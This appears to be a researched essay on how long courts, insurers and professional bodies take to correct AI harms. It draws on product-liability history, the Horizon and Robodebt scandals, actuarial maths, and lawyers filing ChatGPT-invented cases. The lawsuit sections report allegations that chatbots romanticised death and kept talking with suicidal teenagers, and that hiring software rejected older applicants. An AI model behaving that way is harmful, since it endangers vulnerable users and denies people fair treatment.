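In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer consider judges who are biased but cannot ignore precedent. A judge who dislikes an earlier ruling can distinguish it by pointing to a fact the earlier judges did not consider. Suppose one judge holds app makers liable for wrong doses. A judge who favours companies might make an exception for apps that display a warning, and one who favours patients might then exclude warnings in tiny print. Even if each judge is pursuing a personal agenda, the rule comes to take more relevant facts into account.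 Gennaioli and Shleifer find that, on average, biases cancel out and the law becomes more precise.

None of these three theories predicts how many years the improvement takes. Landes and Posner's *Legal Precedent* (1976) treats precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as circumstances change. If courts add n useful precedents a year and a fraction δ of the stock becomes obsolete each year, the stock levels off at n/δ. With ten new precedents a year, it would level off at 200 if 5% became obsolete each year, but at only 40 if 25% did. Rapid change in AI could therefore leave companies and victims with less guidance even if courts kept adding precedents at the same rate. A ruling on one model's safeguards might be useless within a year, but a ruling that chatbots are products could last for decades.

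### How manufacturers became liable

The law on defective products took more than a century to reach its modern form. In 1842, English judges heard a claim from a mail-coach driver named Winterbottom, who was lamed when his coach collapsed. He sued a man named Wright, who had agreed with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in good repair. The judges held that Wright owed Winterbottom nothing because the two had no contract with each other. One judge feared that there would otherwise be no limit to who could sue.

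New York's judges accepted this rule but made exceptions for especially dangerous things. In 1852 they held a seller liable for poison labelled as a harmless medicine. They later did the same for a scaffold (1882) and a coffee urn that exploded (1909), but not for a saw's flywheel (1870) or a steam boiler (1873).

*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) turned the exceptions into the general rule. Donald MacPherson was injured in 1910 when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, not to MacPherson, and had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Buick was still liable, because a manufacturer must take care whenever a carelessly made product would foreseeably endanger people. English judges adopted a similar principle in 1932, but Massachusetts did not accept Cardozo's until 1946.

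Victims still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which was difficult when all the evidence was inside its factory. Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed removing this requirement in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. His court agreed in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool threw a piece of wood at its owner's head. Under the new rule, called strict liability, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product causes an injury, however careful the company was. Most states adopted the rule within about a decade.

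This history fits Gennaioli and Shleifer's account well, since judges spent decades adding distinctions before Cardozo turned them into a general principle. It supports Priest less clearly, because although courts eventually abandoned the rule of 1842, railways, factories and cars had injured a great many people by then.

Courts may settle liability for AI in less than the 121 years from Winterbottom to Greenman, because people injured by a chatbot can already rely on Cardozo's and Traynor's rules. They may only need to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Legislators can also settle that question directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees such reforms as a response to the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque system that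 several companies helped to build. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The EU never adopted a companion directive on AI liability.

### Horizon and Robodebt

Courts can also prolong a harm by trusting faulty software. In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and had to make up any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist.

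| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Installation begins |
| January 2007 | A judge orders the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton to repay about £26,000, plus £321,000 in costs |
| May 2009 | The magazine *Computer Weekly* reports sub-postmasters' complaints |
| July 2013 | Outside investigators report defects that had affected 76 branches |
| 2015 | The Post Office stops prosecuting |
| 2016 | A group that grows to 555 people sues the Post Office |
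| December 2019 | The Post Office settles, and a judge finds that early versions of Horizon were not remotely robust |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions |
| May 2024 | Parliament quashes most of the rest |

Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on the Horizon accounting software. The software's fault went unnoticed despite the number of cases, because each looked like ordinary theft or false accounting. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no judge examined the software in their cases.

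Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. After Parliament repealed this requirement, courts presumed that the computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. This made matters worse for defendants in the Post Office cases, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The government did not ask for views on changing the presumption until January 2025.

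The group lawsuit succeeded because combining hundreds of complaints revealed the pattern and helped the claimants attract outside funding. Legal and funding costs still took about £46 million of the £57.75 million settlement, leaving roughly £21,000 per person.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended sooner. From 2015, the government used software that spread people's annual income evenly over the year, then demanded repayment if the result did not match the fortnightly earnings they had reported. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that this method had no legal basis, but the decisions were private and the government did not appeal, so they set no precedent. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt. It conceded a second lawsuit that November and in 2020 announced refunds of about A$720 million. The flaw was probably easier to expose than Horizon's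 because it lay in a simple formula rather than hidden software errors.

### Which AI disputes reach federal judges?

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) searched US federal court opinions up to April 2026 and found 559 disputes in which AI played a role. The number has more than doubled since 2023.

| Subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| AI used in litigation, such as documents that a party wrote with AI | 217 |
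| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The largest group of opinions is about lawyers and litigants using AI, not about people whom AI has harmed elsewhere. Even the count of 38 opinions on harmful conduct overstates the number of injuries, because it includes a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying.

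Discrimination makes up 14.9% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, but only 6.4% (22 of 342) of the court opinions that remain after excluding those about AI used in litigation. The comparison is rough because the database covers the whole world, but it suggests that many people who suffer discrimination by AI never get a ruling.

Yu and Hutson suggest several reasons: victims must show a concrete injury, arbitration clauses keep them out of court, and Section 230 can end a case before anyone examines the algorithm. They also cite the need to prove that discrimination was intentional. This explanation is weaker for employment, where people can still bring disparate-impact cases without proving intent. A more basic obstacle is that victims may not know what happened. After an applicant rejected by a tutoring company's software applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview,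 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission learned that the software rejected older applicants.

Plaintiffs also choose the claims that are easiest to prove, such as that a company advertised its product misleadingly or collected data without consent, rather than that its model caused an injury. Eight state attorneys general did this when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A victory could make companies advertise more carefully without settling how safe a chatbot has to be.

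The count misses many of the most important disputes. Those eight suits are in state courts, as are most of the suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. The search also left out opinions that used only words such as "algorithm". Judges write opinions months or years after a suit begins, so even a complete count would show which harms people were suing over some time ago.

### Four lawsuits

| Case | Harm | Filed | Main steps since |
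|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Fatal crash, April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025; judge upholds it, February 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Rejections from more than 100 jobs | February 2023 | Judge lets the case proceed, July 2024; it becomes a nationwide collective action, May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | Judge lets most claims proceed, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 |
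| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Joined with similar suits, January 2026; still pending in December 2026 |

Of the four, only *Benavides* has produced a verdict, more than six years after the crash. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury held Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Discovery mattered a great deal, since an expert working for the victims recovered important crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data.

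Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million and said after the verdict that it would appeal. The next month it settled two other Autopilot cases in California. A large verdict can therefore bring other victims compensation sooner while leaving judges with fewer cases to decide.

Derek Mobley says that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him. In July 2024 a judge held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, although Hilbert describes a company in the case as having been "held liable". Yu and Hutson, who searched in April 2026, still describe the bias as an allegation.

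Workday has already told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in question, which shows how widely employers use them. Surveys of AI adoption don't collect such figures, so a lawsuit can help measure exposure to these tools long before anyone proves harm.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" this at that stage, and allowed Garcia to proceed with her claim that the app was a defective product. The parties settled before any appeals court could review the ruling, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

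The parents of Adam Raine also argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In January 2026 a judge joined their suit with about a dozen others so that the families could share discovery. The cases then waited for the court to assign a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

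By December there were 33 suits in the group. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability. The suits arose from GPT-4o, which is no longer available in ChatGPT. US law requires a company to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit, so OpenAI has a reason to keep a copy of the model.

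Lawsuits against social media companies offer a rough guide to how long courts could take to settle the law on AI. Courts consolidated the federal suits in 2022, and the first trial, in a California state court, was due to start in January 2026, according to *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. The jury found against Meta and Google. At the same pace, the first of the coordinated trials against OpenAI would start in about 2029. That trial could start sooner, because the judge can choose a few test cases and some of the legal questions now have partial answers.

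### Do companies change before judgment?

A company that has been sued over a product has good reasons to fix it before the verdict. Each new injury could bring another plaintiff, and a jury may punish the company more severely if it knew of a danger and did nothing. Under US federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the product was defective.

OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, a year after Garcia sued and a year before the scheduled trial. The Australian government stopped relying solely on its averaging formula in November 2019, days before it conceded the lawsuit.

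The chatbot companies faced pressure from government as well as from the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. The lawsuits probably helped prompt both by making the conversations public.

Tesla seems to have responded more to its regulator than to lawsuits. It recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, after a federal investigation of more than two years. The Post Office spent years defending its Horizon accounting software in court. A lawsuit is likely to change conduct soonest when the harm is shocking, the public can see the evidence and the company can fix the product cheaply. Biased hiring software often meets none of these conditions.

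Early changes may also be too weak. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes his family's decision to join the litigation in California. Their suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who see no danger have little reason to turn on the controls.

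## How long insurers take to price a new risk

An insurer can act on a dangerous product without waiting for a regulator or a court. Suppose the company behind the dosing app buys liability insurance, which pays people who successfully sue the company. The insurer then loses money when the app poisons a child, so it has a reason to make the app safer. It can charge a lower premium if the app asks parents whether they mean pounds or kilograms. It can also require a pharmacist to test every update, send its own inspector to try the app, or refuse to insure the company.

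All four tools work better with loss data. Without it, the insurer doesn't know how many overdoses the extra question prevents, so it can't work out how large a discount to offer. It may require an expensive precaution that achieves nothing, and its inspector may look for the wrong faults. An insurer that can't tell safe apps from dangerous ones can only charge them all the same price or refuse to cover any of them.

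### How many claims are enough?

The classical credibility standard is the traditional actuarial rule for when an insurer can set prices entirely from its own records. It requires a 90% probability that the observed claim frequency is within 5% of the true frequency.

Suppose claims occur independently and at a steady rate. If an insurer expects n claims, the standard deviation of the actual number is √n, so the typical error is a fraction 1/√n of the total. The number falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its average 90% of the time, so the insurer needs:

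**1.645 / √n = 0.05, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims**

If one policy in 500 produces a claim each year, an insurer needs 541,000 policy-years to observe 1,082 claims. With 50,000 policies, that would take nearly 11 years.

Until then, the insurer gives its own data a weight of Z = √(n / 1,082) and the remaining weight to an earlier estimate, perhaps from a similar product. Suppose that earlier estimate was one claim a year per 1,000 policies, half the true rate. The table shows how the insurer's estimate would change if its own claims matched the true rate exactly.

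| Years of data | Claims | Weight on own data | Estimated yearly claims per 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.96 |

After a year, the premium would reflect only about two thirds of the true risk. This delay depends on how many policies the insurer has, so growth shortens it. If the insurer started with 50,000 policies and the number doubled every year, it would have 1,082 claims in about three years.

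The standard of 1,082 claims covers only how often claims occur. To estimate their total cost equally well, the insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + c²) claims, where c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If c is 3, that is about 10,800 claims, and 50,000 policies would take more than a century to produce them.

AI losses vary widely in size. Gregory Allen's 2026 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, lists four examples: 812 Canadian dollars for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen attributes all four to AI systems generating false content, although criminals deceived Arup, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated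 books it had used for training. An insurer would price these risks separately, so the losses in each group would be closer in size, but each group would contain fewer claims.

### New models and shared faults

The 11-year calculation assumes that the risk stays the same throughout. If the insurer decides that only the last year's claims are relevant to the models its customers now use, it will never have more than about 100 relevant claims, and the weight on its own data will never exceed 0.30. If only the last two months are relevant, the weight falls to 0.12. Older claims remain a good guide only to harms with causes that outlast any one model, such as parents' trust in confident answers.

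Shared faults are a bigger problem. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Suppose the insurer still expects 100 claims a year, but they all come from faults in a model that 100 of its customers use. On average, one fault occurs each year and produces 100 claims. The average cost is unchanged, but the insurer now has to count faults rather than claims, and it would need 1,082 years to see 1,082 of them.

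The insurer would also need much more capital. If claims are independent, a year with 200 claims is practically impossible. If they come from shared faults, any year with two or more faults brings at least 200 claims, and the probability of such a year is about 26%. Insurers usually pass some of their risk to reinsurers, but this helps less if the reinsurers' other clients also insure users of the same model.

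Insurers can price some risks without a long record of claims. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would produce a price quickly, although it would depend heavily on the scenario. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes judging AI agents by their recorded actions, including what data they read, what they delete and how easily someone can undo the damage, but it does not estimate how often real agents cause claims.

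### Boilers, asbestos and cyberattacks

Steam boilers are a good example of insurers making a technology safer. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which spent much of its premium income inspecting the boilers it insured.

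The Hartford company's boiler inspectors could recognize a corroded plate or a jammed safety valve as dangerous without data from many explosions. The owner could repair the fault, and the boiler would change little before the next visit. An explosion also produced a claim at once, so the insurer soon learned what its inspectors had missed. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to insurers, because Massachusetts also passed a boiler law in 1907 and American engineers published a common code in 1915. The Hartford company now belongs to the German reinsurer Munich Re and sells liability insurance for AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*.

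Insurers did much worse with asbestos. For decades they sold American manufacturers general liability policies at prices that allowed very little for disease. The policies typically covered injuries that occurred while they were in force, even if the victim sued much later. In 1973 an appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker. In 1981 another court held that every insurer that had covered a manufacturer between a worker's first exposure and his diagnosis could be liable. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and insurers adopted standard asbestos exclusions in the mid-1980s. By 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims, at a total cost of around $70 billion.

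Better statistics would not have helped insurers price asbestos risk, because the diseases take at least ten years to appear. An insurer that began covering a new asbestos factory in 1950 would have had ten years of data by 1960, with almost no claims for these diseases. The credibility standard measures whether there is enough data, but it assumes that the claims have already arrived.

Cyberattacks came between these extremes. Insurers began selling narrow cyber policies with low limits in the late 1990s, but many ordinary property and liability policies neither explicitly covered nor explicitly excluded cyber losses, a situation the industry calls silent cover. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, but they lost on appeal in 2023 and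 settled in January 2024.

In July 2019, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, the insurance market Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. The change took effect in stages from January 2020. Allen estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, with much of the useful data coming from large breaches between 2013 and 2017.

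Insurers eventually learned to price cyber risk. Even then, cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Allen cites. Insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks.

### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurers have both added and removed AI cover, sometimes in the same month.

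| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Munich Re introduces a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed target |
| March 2024 | Coalition adds cover for some AI-related security failures and deepfake payment fraud |
| October 2024 | AXA XL adds cover for companies that develop their own generative AI |
| January 2026 | Standard exclusion forms for generative AI become available, and Testudo launches a policy for lawsuits over generative AI |
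| June 2026 | CFC adds explicit AI cover to seven types of policy |
| July 2026 | Verisk confirms that it is drafting exclusions for AI agents |

The exclusion forms come from Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. They let an insurer remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. According to Allen, more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. He describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", and argues that many businesses will treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal.

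But an insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG got approval and said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. They had no data on how many insurers had adopted the new forms, but found that the largest group of insurers neither covers AI explicitly nor excludes it. Policies that don't mention AI may turn out not to cover AI losses. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

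Allen also reproduces a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count exaggerates the gap in coverage. A policy that covers lawsuits by employees would not cover patent infringement even if no AI were involved, and a business needs only one of its policies to cover each risk.

The gap is clearer for large losses. Armilla's dedicated AI policies cover up to $25 million per customer, and those of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) cover up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement, and that the company has warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophe could exceed what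 insurers can cover.

Businesses want AI cover, so weak demand does not explain the delay in pricing it. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand was stronger among businesses that were more exposed to AI risks or had suffered severe AI failures, so an insurer that charged everyone an average price might attract mostly high-risk businesses.

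In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey say they think the worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies that are silent on AI already cover some AI liability, and they expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right about the market, but if AI insurance also took 20 years, it would not mature until the 2040s. Schwarcz and Wolff's findings also suggest that even a thriving market might not prevent many losses.

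### What the counts of incidents and lawsuits measure

In October 2026 the trade press reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) treats them as the beginnings of a record for insurers. Both counts come from the RAND report, which took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation.

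The two sets describe different problems. Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84%), while 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Neither set records insurance claims or how much AI was in use, so an insurer could not use them to calculate a premium for a clinic with a chatbot.

Another widely repeated figure is a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI, from a March 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) measures the rise from 2012, while Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) measures it from 2021, as Allen does. The later year is almost certainly right, because there was no generative AI industry in 2012, which is probably a typo for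 2021. The total had passed 700 by 2025, so a 978% rise implies a starting total of only about 65.

Insurers care more about lawsuits per unit of use than about the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by an AI insurer, compares lawsuits over the most advanced AI with business spending on access to such models. Since 2023, lawsuits have roughly tripled while spending has risen 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen by about 88%. The 978% figure could therefore be a misleading measure of risk. The fall does not show that AI has become safer, though, because lawsuits follow harm by months or years and many of them concern consumers rather than businesses.

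*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but that it is not among the 20 largest categories in claims data. The insurer Allianz explains that staff file many AI losses under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. If an insurer labels one AI claim in five, it will take five times as long to reach 1,082 claims, and its estimate will still be a fifth of the true rate.

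### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and divides the question in two.

Insurance can do the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care. This may happen because they are racing competitors, have overconfident founders, or expect the government to rescue them. It may also happen because they are what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the harm they could cause.

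Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $1 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. But the company can lose only its $10 million, so the measure would save it just $50,000 a year on average, and it won't buy it. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would save $5 million a year on average, so it could offer the company a discount large enough to make the measure worth buying.

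The company would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because the premium would be at least $10 million a year, as much as all its assets. A policy with today's $50 million limit would not solve the problem either, because the measure would save the insurer only $250,000 a year, a quarter of the measure's cost.

Whether insurers achieve this potential depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Boilers had a specialised insurer whose inspectors could find faults. Cyber insurers could lose customers to competitors if their security requirements were too strict. AI insurance looks more like cyber insurance in this respect. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which Allen cites, found that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and rely mostly on opinion.

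In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) recommends requiring the largest AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. He would not let them use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the loss would stay within the same business. Under joint ownership, each developer would have a reason to monitor the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. But an insurer owned by AI companies might be reluctant to demand expensive precautions from all of them at once. Trout joined AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from such a law, though he writes that he finished the research first.

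He expects less from insurance against ordinary product accidents, because a company that sells a dangerous product already stands to lose customers. The dosing app's maker would face that risk only once parents knew the app was causing the overdoses.

### Is an exclusion a warning or a withdrawal?

The standard AI exclusions became available about three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas US regulators take eight years on average to write a workplace safety standard. Insurers also did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed.

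A refusal to insure can be an accurate early warning. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurance company Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned away asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Britain's first rules on asbestos dust came 13 years later. But regulators did not act on the insurers' warning, and other insurers went on covering asbestos manufacturers for decades.

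The AI exclusions contain less information than that refusal did. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would apply equally to a chatbot that gives medical advice and a spelling checker. A customer learns from this that the insurer is worried, but not which use is dangerous or how to make it safer. If the exclusion were limited to medical advice without human review, the customer would learn which use worries the insurer and that human review could make it safer.

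Losing cover can still make a large company more careful, because it must pay for any harm itself. A small company may carry on as before. If the firm behind the dosing app has $2 million in assets and an injured child needs $5 million of care, an exclusion leaves the family at least $3 million short. The insurer no longer has a reason to test the app, and it will not receive the claims data it needs to offer cover later.

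When insurers broadly exclude AI risks, they therefore mostly stop helping to correct them, unless customers replace the lost cover with a policy that requires precautions. A few customers can already buy such a policy. AIUC insures AI agents only if they meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. These evaluators have a harder job than boiler inspectors had, because an agent may run on a different model by the next test.

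## How long professional bodies take to change practice

Professional bodies can correct how people use AI even when they have no power over the companies that make it. Besides issuing guidance against the dosing app, a paediatric association could cover such software in doctors' mandatory training. A medical board could suspend the licence of a doctor who ignored the guidance. Peer review applies to individual pieces of work, where a colleague who reviews a doctor's cases, or a referee who reads a paper before publication, may catch an error that the doctor or author missed.

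Issuing a rule often takes less time than changing practice. Suppose the association publishes its guidance after two months, and in each later month 5% of the doctors who still recommend the app stop doing so. Half will have stopped about 14 months after publication, but a tenth will still be recommending it after 45 months. The two months before publication are part of the decision delay, and the time after it is implementation delay.

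### Invented cases in court

Law is a good test because judges discuss invented citations in public rulings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 March 2023 | Roberto Mata's lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented |
| 15 March 2023 | Lawyers for the airline Avianca tell the court they cannot find the cases |
| 22 June 2023 | The judge fines Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000 |
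| November 2023 | California's state bar issues guidance on generative AI |
| 29 July 2024 | The American Bar Association (ABA) issues Formal Opinion 512 |
| May 2026 | Florida's Supreme Court requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist |

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court fined the plaintiff's lawyers less than four months after they filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but he punished the lawyers mainly for standing by the cases. He needed no new rule to punish them, because lawyers already had a duty not to mislead a court.

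Opinion 512 came 13 months after the fine and 20 months after ChatGPT's release. It explains how lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, apply to generative AI, according to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. The ABA is a voluntary association, so its opinions are advisory, and state authorities decide whether to discipline lawyers. Several states had issued their own guidance before Opinion 512, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Twenty months is short compared with the eight years OSHA takes on average to issue a safety standard, but an advisory opinion is much easier to produce.

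Florida's binding requirement took almost three years from the *Mata* ruling, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Did lawyers follow the rules?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected rulings on AI-invented material since April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the American figures by year.

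| Year | US cases | Of which lawyers | Fines or other payments | Referrals for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | | | |
| 2024 | 37 | | | |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 | 58 | 21 |

Part of the increase comes from better detection. Charlotin had to find the earlier cases retrospectively, and lawyers and judges now know what to look for. The increase is not unique to his methods, though. In early June 2026 he had 1,058 US cases, while among legal research services, Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797. Yu and Hutson's search of federal opinions found 217 about AI in litigation. All these counts must miss many cases. State courts handle nearly all American cases but supply only about a third of Charlotin's US entries, probably because most of their trial rulings are hard to search.

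Wider use of AI explains more of the rise in court filings that contain material invented by AI. Researchers at Stanford compared complaints filed in county courts with filings known to contain such material. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, San Francisco had a similar share, and both figures exclude debt-collection cases. The exact level is uncertain. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated theirs against known cases.

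Rising counts of court filings with invented cases can't alone show that the profession failed to make its members more careful, because nobody has measured over time what share of AI-assisted filings contain one. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while that share fell by half, the count would still rise fivefold.

Other evidence does suggest that guidance had no effect on many lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Dozens had entered the database since Opinion 512. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Such firms rarely have anyone whose job is to read ethics opinions and check colleagues' briefs. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised four times in 30 days. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing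 fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to repeat the error and then did.

Lawyers accounted for more cases in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The most plausible explanation is that wider use of AI drove the increase and the profession's response was too weak to offset it. Still, the United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

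### Are the errors now declining?

Robert reports that the worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that he had counted "more than 1,200" by early April. Robert's figures imply about 1,400 up to the end of March, so up to 200 of those cases may have entered the database later. Just 59 late additions to the third quarter would bring it level with the second.

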